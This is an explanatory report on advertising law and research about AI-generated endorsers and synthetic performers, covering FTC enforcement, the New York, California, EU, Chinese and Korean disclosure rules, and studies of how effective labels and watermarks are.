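The FTC's Endorsement Guides (16 CFR 255) are older than the rule and cover more. They explain how the agency applies section 5 to endorsements and carry no penalties of their own. The agency adopted the current edition in *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023). The Guides' definition of an endorsement in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations) covers testimonials from experts and celebrities as well as customers.

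Under the Guides, advertisers who present people as actual consumers have long had to use actual consumers or clearly disclose that they haven't. An actor may speak a real customer's words, and the FTC confirmed that section 465.2 does not prohibit this.

Under the current Guides in the eCFR, an endorsement that uses the image of someone other than the real endorser is deceptive "if it misrepresents a material attribute of the endorser". A commenter on the FTC's rule gave the example of a very fit actor standing in for an ordinary customer in an advert for a health product. The FTC replied that the Guides cover this problem and that section 465.2 does not.

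A clinic that puts a generated face beside a real patient's words to protect her privacy doesn't violate section 465.2 if she had the treatment and told the truth about it. The image could still be deceptive under the Guides if the generated woman has perfect skin and the patient's scars are still visible. A face of roughly the patient's age with skin like hers would avoid that problem.

The Guides also cover the claim of independence, which section 465.2 leaves out. Chambers' *Advertising and Marketing 2025*, a guide by practising lawyers, concludes that a brand using a virtual influencer must disclose that it controls or pays for the character, and must be able to support what the character claims about the product. A cream-maker that runs Maria's account must therefore disclose its role, and labelling her as AI-generated would not do that.

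### Enforcement so far

The FTC's first public step under the rule was to send warning letters to ten companies on 22 December 2025. It did not name the companies, according to *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The published template gives the example of a company that paid employees for five-star reviews from friends and family, some of whom had never used its services. Each company had five business days to describe how it would comply. The letters contained no formal finding that anyone had broken the rule.

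Two cases followed in the spring of 2026. In April, the FTC alleged that TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, had displayed several thousand five-star customer reviews that its own employees wrote. It also alleged that TruHeight used bots to run social media profiles that appeared to belong to real users and to post comments on the company's own pages. TruHeight settled, and according to the FTC, the final order imposes a $4 million judgment. Because the company and its two principals couldn't afford the full amount, the order suspends most of it once they pay $750,000. It also bars them from misrepresenting that a reviewer exists or has used a product.

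In May, the US government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago-area company. They allege that it posed as thousands of local repair firms, invented customers to praise them, and took tens of millions of dollars from consumers. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) describes a "Lance Smith" who gave five stars to 29 electrical firms in different cities at around the same time. In one reply, the supposed owner thanked him as "James". Two other supposed customers had fake names and stolen photos of a North Carolina professor and a former executive in Virginia. These are allegations, but the complaint also says the company admitted that some third parties had created reviews that did not come from customers.

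Many of the reviews in the complaint date from January 2024, before the rule took effect in October 2024. The government alleges that the company kept producing fake reviews after it learned of the investigation in February 2024. To win penalties under the rule, the government will need to show violations that occurred after the rule took effect.

Both cases are about written reviews, and neither depends on a generated face. However, the evidence in the Premium Home Service complaint suggests that investigators who can demand a seller's records could prove that a generated customer is fake without judging whether the face looks real. With a generated portrait, no professor would have recognised herself, but the company's customer database would still have had no "Lance Smith", and the repeated wording and shared internet addresses would still have linked the accounts.

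The NAD, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, reviews national adverts, often after a competitor complains, and recommends changes. Compliance is voluntary, but if a company refuses, the NAD can refer it to the FTC. In August 2026, the NAD's vice-president told MediaPost that an avatar cannot have used a product. That was not a ruling, but advertisers can infer from it how the NAD is likely to treat a generated customer.

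### Britain and the EU

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. Since April 2025, the list has included submitting a fake consumer review or commissioning someone else to write one. A review is fake if it purports to reflect a person's genuine experience but doesn't. British law has no separate test for whether the reviewer exists, but this definition covers invented reviewers because a person who doesn't exist can't have had a genuine experience.

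The most important difference from the American rule is that a British website that publishes reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones, whereas the FTC's rule exempts a website that merely hosts them. The Act also bans offering services that help traders produce fake reviews. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the Act, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. For a large company, that could be far more than the American penalty for a handful of reviews.

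An annex to the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists banned practices. Since May 2022, these have included submitting or commissioning "false consumer reviews or endorsements" to promote products. Traders also may not say that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check. An older entry bans traders from posing as consumers, which closely fits the account in Maria's name. Regulators don't have to prove that a practice on the list changed anyone's decision.

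The Danish adverts described earlier, in which invented customers recommended real companies, appear to fall within the ban on false endorsements. The directive separately prohibits false information that is likely to change an average consumer's decision, so a company would gain little by arguing that it does not "submit" an endorsement when it writes one into its own advert. Blaming an outside agency would not help much either, because the ban on false endorsements also covers commissioning them. Denmark's consumer council judged the adverts misleading, but it is a consumer organisation and its opinion is not a legal decision.

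### The contact lenses in Guangzhou

Fang Taozi is the heroine of an AI-generated Chinese drama about a small-town girl who moves to the city to become a model. According to *“戴了一天很舒服”，没有眼睛的AI演员代言美瞳被罚6.8万* (2026), an article on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), the director gave her freckles, occasional dark circles under her eyes and patchy foundation so that she would look less like other generated characters. Two days after the series began in June 2026, an account in her name started posting about cooking, exercise and buying flowers, and it gained more than 550,000 followers.

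In early August, the company behind the AI-generated character Fang Taozi published an advert for coloured contact lenses on her account. She told viewers that she had worn the lenses all day, that they were comfortable and that she could blink without worrying. Many people objected that a generated character couldn't have tried them on. The market regulator in Guangzhou's Panyu district opened a case on 11 August and fined the company 68,288 yuan on 13 November, according to *AI虚拟人“方桃子”称美瞳“戴一天很舒服”，运营方被罚68288元* (徐, 2026), a report by the state broadcaster China National Radio.

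The regulator had two grounds. The first was false advertising, because the company had invented the effect of using the product. The second was that the company had published the advert without the official review certificate required for adverts for these lenses, which belong to China's strictest class of medical devices. That requirement applies regardless of who is speaking in the advert.

Using a human actress would not by itself have avoided either problem. The company would still have needed the certificate even if she had worn the lenses and truthfully called them comfortable. With or without the certificate, the claim of comfort would still have been invented if she had never worn them. The reported grounds don't include misleading viewers into thinking that Fang was real.

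The regulator imposed a single fine under article 55 of China's Advertising Law, so we can't tell how much of it was for the invented experience. The fine equals the fee for the advert, which the company never received because the order was incomplete. It is also well below the 168,000 yuan the company had been quoting for Fang's shortest adverts, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 紫牛新闻's *AI演员方桃子接美瞳广告争议有后续* (2026). Fang's account was still operating normally after the decision. Such a fine may not deter a company that expects to sell many of these adverts.

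### A spokesperson everyone knows is fictional

Fang's case is difficult because many of her followers knew her from an AI drama. Suppose the cream-maker goes further and states prominently in every advert that Maria is a generated character, so nobody believes she exists, but still has her say that her eczema cleared in three weeks. Is the advert legal?

In the US, whether an invented endorser is illegal depends partly on whether viewers think a real person had the experience described. The FTC agreed with advertisers that it would be unreasonable to treat "an obviously fictional dramatization" as an endorsement. For example, viewers know that a cartoon tiger hasn't eaten the cereal he praises. But if a realistic woman describes her symptoms week by week, viewers could easily think that the advertiser has given a real customer's story a generated face. The advert would then misrepresent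 a customer's experience by implication, even though everyone knows that the woman is fictional.

The advertiser also has to consider who will see the advert, because a character is openly fictional only if those people understand that she is. Fang's fans may know she is fictional, but someone who sees only a short clip of her may not. Phoenix quotes a viewer of the drama who joked that they could no longer tell AI from reality.

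Even if every viewer understands that Maria is invented, the cream-maker is claiming that its product can clear eczema in three weeks. It needs evidence for that claim whether the speaker is a customer, an actress or a cartoon. The advert is probably lawful in the US if the company has good evidence and viewers recognise the story as fiction, but without that evidence it is illegal, however clearly it labels Maria.

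British advertising rules lead to a similar result. Advertisers must normally hold proof that a testimonial is genuine, unless it is obviously fictitious. In either case, they must be able to support what the advert claims about the product.

The Guangzhou decision was apparently stricter. According to Chinese press reports, the regulator treated the comfort claim as false because Fang had never worn the lenses. The reports don't mention whether it asked if real wearers found them comfortable. The NAD vice-president's comment makes more sense as a point about evidence, that an avatar's supposed experience gives buyers no reason to believe a product works. The comment could also support the Guangzhou approach, since it is true of every avatar, even when viewers know what they are watching, but it is equally true of the cartoon tiger.

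The cream-maker can avoid most of this uncertainty by changing what Maria says. If it has tested the cream on people with eczema, she can report how many of them improved and how long it took. She wouldn't need to have had eczema herself, because she would be presenting the results of a real test.

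## When must an advertiser disclose that a person is generated?

In New York, an advertiser that knowingly uses a generated person must disclose it in the advert, even if the advert isn't misleading. The European Commission reads the EU's AI Act in much the same way, and California will have a similar rule for video adverts from January 2027. China requires labels on generated content that people post online, while South Korea's main AI law puts the duty on companies that supply AI tools. The bans on fake testimonials still apply, so disclosing that Maria is generated doesn't make her eczema story lawful.

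### New York's synthetic performers

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) describes it as the first such law in the country. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) adds a disclosure duty to section 396-b of the General Business Law.

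A business that produces an advert for its goods or services must "conspicuously disclose" that the advert includes a synthetic performer, if it has "actual knowledge" of this. A synthetic performer is a digital figure, made with generative AI or another software algorithm, that is meant to look like a human performer but is "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer".

As the law firm Croke Fairchild points out in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), a synthetic performer's presence in an advert triggers the duty to disclose, whether or not the advert misleads anyone. Unlike the FTC's rule on testimonials, the duty applies even if every buyer would have bought the product anyway. The governor's broad reason for this, in a press release quoted in Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers”* (2025),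 is that synthetic performers can make it harder to tell "fact from fiction".

Actual knowledge is a much easier standard for advertisers than the FTC's "should have known". If an agency delivers the picture without mentioning AI and the cream-maker never asks, the cream-maker may not have to disclose that the person is generated. The agency does know, but the law applies to businesses that deal in what the advert promotes, and the agency doesn't sell the cream. On a literal reading, neither business would then have to make the disclosure.

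The law also doesn't define "conspicuously" or prescribe any wording. RollWorks' *AI-Generated Human (Synthetic Performer) Ad Disclosures*, a help page for advertisers, suggests phrases such as "AI Generated Synthetic Performer". Small print like that in the Guess advert in *Vogue* would be risky, because a notice that readers have to search for is hardly conspicuous.

It is less obvious whether a woman in a still photograph is giving a "performance", but the statute suggests that she is. It covers adverts "in any medium" and protects newspapers, magazines and billboards from liability for publishing an advert without the notice. They would hardly need that protection if the notice requirement never applied to still pictures.

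The law exempts audio adverts and adverts that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. It also exempts adverts for films, games and other expressive works, if the advert uses the generated figure in a way consistent with the work. An advert for the novel with the generated woman on its cover is probably exempt too, although every example in the statute is audiovisual.

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The statute doesn't specify whether a violation is a whole campaign, one advert or each time the advert appears. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law gives consumers no express right to sue, which probably leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Unless courts find many violations in a single campaign, a large brand could treat these sums as a minor cost.

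### The EU and "existing persons"

Article 50 of the AI Act requires the "provider", which develops an AI system or has one developed and offers it under its own name, to put machine-readable marks in the system's output. It requires the "deployer", which uses the system professionally, to tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake. People must be able to see or hear that notice without special tools, so the provider's machine-readable mark doesn't satisfy the deployer's duty.

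The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls "existing" the key word and connects it with the risk of impersonation. If "existing persons" means particular real people, the disclosure duty doesn't cover a wholly invented woman like Maria, who doesn't resemble anyone in particular.

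The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) reject that conclusion. Under the guidelines, a generated figure need only resemble someone who "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". They expressly include realistic avatars and personas, and exclude dragons and people who fly unaided. Two of their examples closely match Maria. In one, simulated consumers use a product in a teleshopping-style video, and in the other, a "realistic synthetic influencer" tests a sponsored product. Both need the ordinary deepfake label.

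The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The Commission's best argument is that the rule is meant to prevent deception, and an invented customer can deceive consumers as easily as a copy of a real one. But under the Commission's reading, the word "existing" would mainly exclude imaginary creatures such as dragons, which rarely look authentic anyway. A company facing a large fine could reasonably object that this stretches the word's meaning.

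An advertiser would still be unwise to rely on the narrower reading. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Commission had already interpreted "existing" broadly in its draft guidelines, so the public consultation did not change its position. Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, calls the final approach strict.

The cream-maker's advert might need a label because of the jar, which is an existing object, even if the court accepted the narrower reading for the woman. The Commission treats a generated product image as a deepfake if it can mislead people about the real product, for instance by making it look better than it is.

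The other half of the definition is that the picture would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission treats authenticity as including whether real people took part. A viewer who thinks a model posed with the jar is therefore mistaken about the picture's authenticity, even if she believes nothing false about the cream. The advertiser doesn't have to intend this mistake. It must also consider everyone likely to see the advert, including children and older people, and it may be enough that the picture would falsely appear authentic to one of those groups. This could matter a good deal, since older people judged portraits less accurately in Kim and Kim's experiment.

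Responsibility falls on the deployer, meaning whoever decides how to use the AI system. An agency that generates the woman is a deployer, but a cream-maker that commissions the advert and leaves decisions about AI to the agency is not, nor is a platform that only distributes the advert. The duty also applies to companies outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will see their adverts, but not to purely personal use.

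Works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional still need a notice, but it may appear where it doesn't spoil the work. A publisher could probably disclose a novel's generated cover in the book's description or credits. Some adverts may count as such works, but an advert that just shows a synthetic influencer trying out a product does not.

A written testimonial without a picture can't be a deepfake, because the definition covers only images, audio and video. A separate disclosure duty applies to generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The Commission excludes ordinary advertising copy from this duty, but not copy that makes claims about subjects such as health, so Maria's quotation about her eczema might need a label even without her picture. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility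 for it, but the review must include checking the facts, and a testimonial about an invented recovery would fail that check.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) requires signatories to display a label with the capital letters "AI" where viewers will notice it without clicking, for example in the top right corner of a picture. In a video, the label must appear at the start and after interruptions, and at regular intervals where possible. According to the code, the label concerns the content's origin, not its trustworthiness. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that its own method is adequate. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026.

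All of these legal duties now apply. The deployer's duty began on 2 August 2026. The provider's marking duty began the same day, except for systems already on the market by then, for which EU lawmakers extended the deadline to 2 December. According to DLA Piper, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to meet the code's commitment to make watermark detection work across different companies' systems.

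Advertisers don't have to label deepfakes they generated before 2 August 2026. For text, the date of publication also matters, but for pictures the guidelines mention only the date of generation. A cream-maker could therefore apparently keep using a picture generated in July 2026 without a label, though the Commission encourages it to add one.

### California, China and South Korea

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1050 on 16 September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), sets no start date, so under the state's usual rule the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of a synthetic performer resembles New York's but also includes generated voices.

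The Californian duty applies only if the performer appears "prominently", which means they demonstrate or illustrate the product in the foreground, deliver the narration or sales message, or illustrate or react to that message. A generated crowd in the background usually needs no notice. A required notice must be hard to miss and use words similar to "no human performer is depicted". The law doesn't require actual knowledge. A platform or broadcaster has to remove an advert only after it receives a court order.

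A violation counts as false advertising, which is a misdemeanour in California. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) explains that public prosecutors can also seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and that injured people can sue for an injunction or their money back. LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026) shows that a separate bill on generated figures in health adverts stalled in committee in August. SB 1050 still covers a generated doctor who sells supplements, but it requires only the general notice.

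China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025, and they cover more than pictures of people. AI service providers must put a hidden label in each file's metadata and add a visible one to output that could confuse the public, such as realistic faces. Anyone who posts generated content online must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The platform must check the metadata and add its own notice if it finds signs of AI. A national standard requires the lettering on a picture to be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side.

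Under China's labeling Measures, a provider may give a customer a file without the visible label, but it must first explain the customer's duty to label it and then keep a record for at least six months. The Measures set no fines, so regulators have to penalize violations under other laws.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that develop AI, or offer products and services that use it, to label generated output. The label must be clear when images, sound or video are hard to tell from reality. A cream-maker that only uses an AI tool to make an advert is a "user" and has no labelling duty under the Act. In December 2025, the Korean government announced plans to close this gap through other laws, which would require people who post generated photos and videos to label them.

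| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Who must act | Form of notice | Main exemptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | A synthetic performer appears in an advert | The business that produces an advert for what it sells, if it knows | "Conspicuous"; no set wording | Audio adverts, translation, expressive works, media that publish the advert | $1,000, then $5,000 |
| EU | A deepfake, which the Commission takes to include plausible invented people | The deployer; the provider adds hidden marks | Clear at first exposure; the code uses "AI" | Personal use; lighter rules for evident art and fiction | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
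| California, from 1 January 2027 | A synthetic performer appears prominently | Whoever creates the advert and has it published | Hard to miss, with wording close to the statute's | Expressive works, translation, accessibility features | Up to $2,500 per violation; also a misdemeanour |
| China | Generated content, with or without people | AI service, person who posts, platform | Visible label and metadata | Provider may omit the visible label on request, under conditions | Set by other laws |
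| South Korea (Basic Act) | Generated output | The company that supplies the AI product or service | Clear label if the output is hard to tell from reality | Advertisers who are only users; lighter rules for art | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring a corrective order, after a grace period of at least a year |

### The unnamed woman with the jar

Suppose the cream-maker publishes the picture of the woman without a name or quotation, and also turns it into a short video of her opening the jar.

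Both versions of the advert need a notice in New York if the cream-maker knows the woman is generated. They also need one in the EU on the Commission's reading, although the agency may be responsible for providing it. If the Court of Justice preferred the narrower reading, the advert would need a label in the EU only if something else in it, such as the jar, met the definition.

California's law clearly covers the video, because the woman is in the foreground and illustrates the product. The still picture is harder to classify. The law defines an advertisement as an "audio, video, or audiovisual message", but also includes digital communications and "other representation", so a picture on a website might count. A page in a printed magazine probably doesn't.

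In China, the cream-maker must declare that either version is AI-generated when posting it online. In South Korea, the Basic Act requires the image tool's supplier to label the output but places no duty on the cream-maker.

### Should a generated person's presence be enough?

A rule that requires disclosure whenever an advert contains a generated person is easier to apply than a rule against deception. To show that an advert is misleading, a regulator has to establish what viewers believed and whether it mattered to them. Under New York's disclosure rule, the attorney general would mainly need to show that the person was generated and that the advertiser knew.

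Opponents of SB 1050 replied that such rules are less certain than they look. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), a coalition led by the technology trade group TechNet complained that businesses could reasonably disagree about whether a notice was "clear and conspicuous". It asked for 30 days to correct mistakes and a $25,000 cap on penalties, neither of which is in the final law. The complaint is fair, but an advertiser who is unsure can simply add a prominent notice, whereas doubts about whether a testimonial is true are harder to resolve.

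Supporters also want to protect performers' jobs. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union that sponsored the bill, argued that disclosure would give advertisers and consumers "a clear choice" about replacing human performers. Advertisers can still use generated performers if they disclose them, so the notice protects jobs only if viewers dislike such performers enough to make advertisers reconsider. The union's published argument includes no evidence that viewers do.

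The union also argues that "people deserve to know who is selling to them". The European Commission (2026) likewise speaks of Europeans' "right to know" whether AI made what they see. Some shoppers care how a company makes its adverts, but legislators don't usually require advertisers to disclose everything shoppers might like to know, such as whether a photographer retouched a real model's skin.

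California's Senate committee gives a reason that fits the skin cream better, which is that a synthetic performer can look flawless in a way that no real person can. Ordinary advertising law already prohibits images that mislead buyers about what the cream can do, but a notice would at least warn them that the skin in the ad isn't real. This argument is much weaker for a generated woman holding an insurance brochure.

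The coalition was mainly concerned with that kind of harmless illustration. In a June letter, TechNet (2026) agreed that fake endorsements were a problem but opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The coalition wanted to limit the disclosure duty to adverts likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about something material. It also asked for an exemption for performers who serve "illustrative or thematic purposes" and make no claim about the product. Its examples included blurry figures in the background and a generated hand that faithfully models a product. It warned that consumers would learn to ignore labels that appeared everywhere, a claim the next section examines.

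Legislators adopted neither proposal, but they added the "prominently" test, which deals with the blurry figures. This was a reasonable compromise, because a duty limited to material deception would have added little to existing law, while New York's rule can require a notice for a generated passer-by. *California’s Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* (2026), a comment by the libertarian Reason Foundation on an earlier version, called the bill a useful step that builds on existing advertising law.

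Advertisers might also challenge these laws as compelled speech under the First Amendment. In *Zauderer* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in adverts to prevent consumers from being deceived. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the state probably had a substantial interest in requiring advertisers to disclose that a person is generated, and the statement "no human performer is depicted" is clearly factual.

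Requiring disclosure is harder to defend on that ground when the advert deceives nobody about the product. In *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996), the federal appeals court that covers New York blocked a Vermont law on labelling milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because consumer curiosity alone did not justify the requirement. An advertiser could argue the same about the unnamed woman. New York could reply that viewers falsely believe a real woman posed, which is more than curiosity. The advertiser would answer that this belief doesn't affect what anyone buys. Courts could well side with the state on skin cream and with the advertiser on insurance.

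Federal pre-emption is a more distant threat. On the day Hochul signed New York's law, President Trump used an executive order to tell the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and to ask advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. California's Senate gave SB 1050 its final approval the following August, by 40 votes to none. The best argument for a single federal rule is that national advertisers shouldn't need a different notice for each state. So far that burden is small, because a prominent notice in California's wording would probably satisfy New York's law too.

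## Do labels and hidden markings work?

Labels make viewers somewhat more sceptical of generated pictures, but many of these pictures are never labelled. Hidden markings help platforms find generated pictures, yet in a September 2026 test four big platforms left about two in five generated uploads unlabelled. Even if everyone notices a label, they learn from it only that AI made the picture. That can correct a mistake about an illustration, but it does little to counter a false story.

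### What viewers believe

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label, and later rated how much they believed its claim. Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A drop of 0.25 would move an average viewer from the 50th percentile of belief in the unlabelled group to about the 40th.

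Stronger wording on labels may help. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. But *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan), which tested 877 German Instagram users in April 2025, found almost no difference between "AI-generated" (0.27) and "misleading" (0.28).

Neither result shows that labels help people judge claims correctly. An experiment that tests this also needs true claims and real photographs. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) included both in a survey of 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Participants rejected false claims with generated images 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it didn't. But labels also made them doubt true claims illustrated with generated images. Their d′, which here measures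 how well they told true claims from false ones, was 0.41 with labels in use and 0.47 without. People apparently took the label as a sign that the claim was false. A clinic that puts a generated face beside a real patient's words could therefore lose credibility by labelling the face as generated.

A viewer can also read a label and be persuaded anyway. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found this among 1,601 Americans. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) similarly found that British adults thought labelled content was less accurate but supported the policies it promoted just as much. Both studies tested arguments for policies, so they are only indirect evidence of how a label affects people who watch an invented woman cry over her weight-loss injections.

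All of this assumes that viewers notice the label. The research firm MediaScience showed video adverts to 900 Americans, according to TV Technology's *Study*. Awareness that AI had made the advert rose by 28% with a text label in the first three seconds, and by 36% with a label that stayed on screen throughout. An icon was the least effective, although 42% of respondents preferred it. This is a mild concern for the EU's code of practice, because its "AI" mark is closer to an icon than to a sentence.

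Viewers are also unlikely to notice when a label is wrong. In a laboratory study of 30 people, *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* found that the brain responses it measured were the same for generated and real faces, but changed when a label appeared. A platform that wrongly labels a real customer's video as AI-generated may seriously harm her.

### Clicks, likes and sales

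Advertisers worry most about a field test on Google's display network, which places banner adverts across websites and apps. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that adverts made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than those made by human experts, but that telling consumers about the AI cut the click rate by 31.5%. According to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*, the 31.5% drop is the difference between labelled AI adverts and unlabelled human ones. If both figures have the same baseline, labelling an AI advert would reduce its clicks by about 42%.

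The field test's exact numbers may be unreliable because it probably drew few clicks. Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025* reports that the test had 105,999 ad impressions. *AI Disguise*, a study of display adverts, recorded 116 million clicks from more than 16 billion impressions, or about 0.7%. At that rate, the field test would have produced fewer than 800 clicks, spread over several versions of the advert.

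MediaScience, by contrast, found that none of its labels significantly reduced brand choice, brand attitude or liking for the advert. But it questioned people after they had watched a video, and with 900 people divided among five groups, it could easily have missed a modest effect. For example, Marketing Dive reports that 44% of those who saw the icon felt positive about the brand, compared with 51% of those who saw no label. About 70% of those who saw a text label liked the advert, compared with 63% of those who saw no label. MediaScience also owns an AI video platform, so the result suits its business.

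The click test provides some of the evidence missing from the actors' union's case for disclosure. A label that reduces clicks gives advertisers a reason to hire a person, but also a reason to leave the label off. *AI Disguise* found that AI-generated images outperformed human-made ones only when they didn't look like AI.

On social media, AI labels seem to reduce engagement because viewers feel less connected to the creator, not because they dislike AI in general. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) found this in eight experiments and a study of TikTok after it introduced its disclosure policy. The data covered about 1.1 million posts, according to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, and Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* puts the fall in likes at 7% to 8%. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes a Copenhagen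 Business School study that found the largest drop for emotional posts. An account in Maria's name depends on viewers feeling connected to her, so a label should hurt it more than it would hurt a banner advert for shampoo.

Labels do not always reduce engagement. The "AI-generated" labels Wittenberg tested barely changed people's stated willingness to like or share a post. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study which found that disclosure can increase engagement with short videos while lowering their perceived quality.

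*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a nine-month experiment that measured purchases rather than clicks or likes among 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales website. The experiment labelled summaries of customer reviews, not pictures of people. Among shoppers who saw a summary of strengths and weaknesses, those shown the label "AI-generated" made more requests for a consultation (2,164 against 1,752 without a label) but fewer purchases (38 against 70). The drop in purchases did not appear when the summary listed only strengths. The researchers' explanation is that shoppers assumed the AI had read a great many reviews, and so took the weaknesses more seriously. If that is right, an AI label can make a message more believable.

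### When unlabelled pictures gain credibility

If some posts on a page carry an AI label, viewers may infer that the unlabeled ones are real. Researchers first described this "implied truth effect" with fact-checking labels on headlines. It would help a seller who never labels Maria, because other people's honest labels would make her look more genuine.

There is decent evidence that labelling only some content makes the rest seem more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found this effect in two experiments with 11,044 people. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed each person twelve posts, six of them with generated or altered images, and two of their three groups saw labels on three of those six. Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised that of unlabelled images by 0.019. Höltervennhoff and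 colleagues found that people were more likely to believe false claims beside human-made images when labels were in use.

It is less certain that the effect helps fakes. When Pawelczyk and colleagues analysed unlabelled real and generated images separately, the increase was clear for real photographs (0.024) but smaller and not statistically significant for generated ones (0.011). The study was too small to show that the effect differs between the two kinds of image. Greater trust in real photographs is a benefit, particularly for real customers whom viewers might otherwise suspect of being fake.

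These averages give a rough estimate of the share of generated pictures that must be labelled before labels lower overall belief in them. That share is about 17% if belief in unlabelled fakes rises by 0.019, and about 11% if it rises by 0.011. Both figures assume that the rise is the same however many pictures are labelled, but people who hardly ever see a label probably draw no conclusion from its absence.

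The technology companies that opposed California's bill worried instead that consumers would learn to ignore labels that appear everywhere. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an advertising industry body, also warns of "label fatigue", according to MediaPost. These experiments can't show whether that happens, because they mostly show people a few posts in one sitting. People relied on labels too much in that sitting, but they might still start to ignore them after months of seeing them on harmless pictures.

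### How hidden markings work

Two techniques record in a picture's file that AI made it, which lets a platform label the picture without asking the person who posted it.

The first is signed metadata, for which the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It works as follows:

1. The image tool writes a record of how the file came about, such as the name of the AI model and the date.
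2. It calculates a "hash" of the picture, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the picture.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key, and attaches both to the file with a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. A platform recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If both match, the record comes from that signer and the picture hasn't changed since.
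5. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed entry, so the file carries its history.

A camera can sign a real photograph in the same way, so the standard can also support a claim that a picture is authentic.

The second technique is a watermark in the pixels, such as Google's SynthID. During or after generation, software changes the picture slightly, in a pattern that people can't see. It spreads the pattern widely so that the signal survives if part of it is lost. A detector built for that pattern can then estimate whether it is present. A watermark carries much less information than a signed record, and usually only the company's own detector can read it.

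The signed record travels alongside the picture, and platforms often drop it when they make their own copy of an upload. A watermark is part of the picture and is designed to survive routine resizing and compression. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) saw this pattern in *Drowning in AI Slop* when they posted generated files to social media and downloaded them again. Most of the original markings were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a new signed record to files it had labelled.

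A picture without a mark may still be AI-generated, because it may have lost its mark or come from a tool that never added one. Even when a mark survives, it doesn't show how someone is using the picture.

### What the platforms require, and what they label

Rijsbosch and colleagues compared the rules of four platforms in August 2026. The next month they tested the platforms' automatic labels by uploading 17 pictures and videos from ten AI tools. Their prompt asked for a hyperrealistic person walking down the street, so every upload showed an invented person.

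| Platform | What users must label | Where the label appears | Test uploads labelled automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic audio, but not still pictures | On the post, or only in its description | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people | On the post | 10 of 17 |
| X | No general requirement | On the post | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | On the video, or only in its description | 5 of 8 (videos only) |

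The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%, although 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of OpenAI's files, while Instagram and X labelled all of them. Better checking for the signals would close much of this gap. The results are still better than in an earlier test by the publication Indicator, in which Instagram labelled 14% of uploads.

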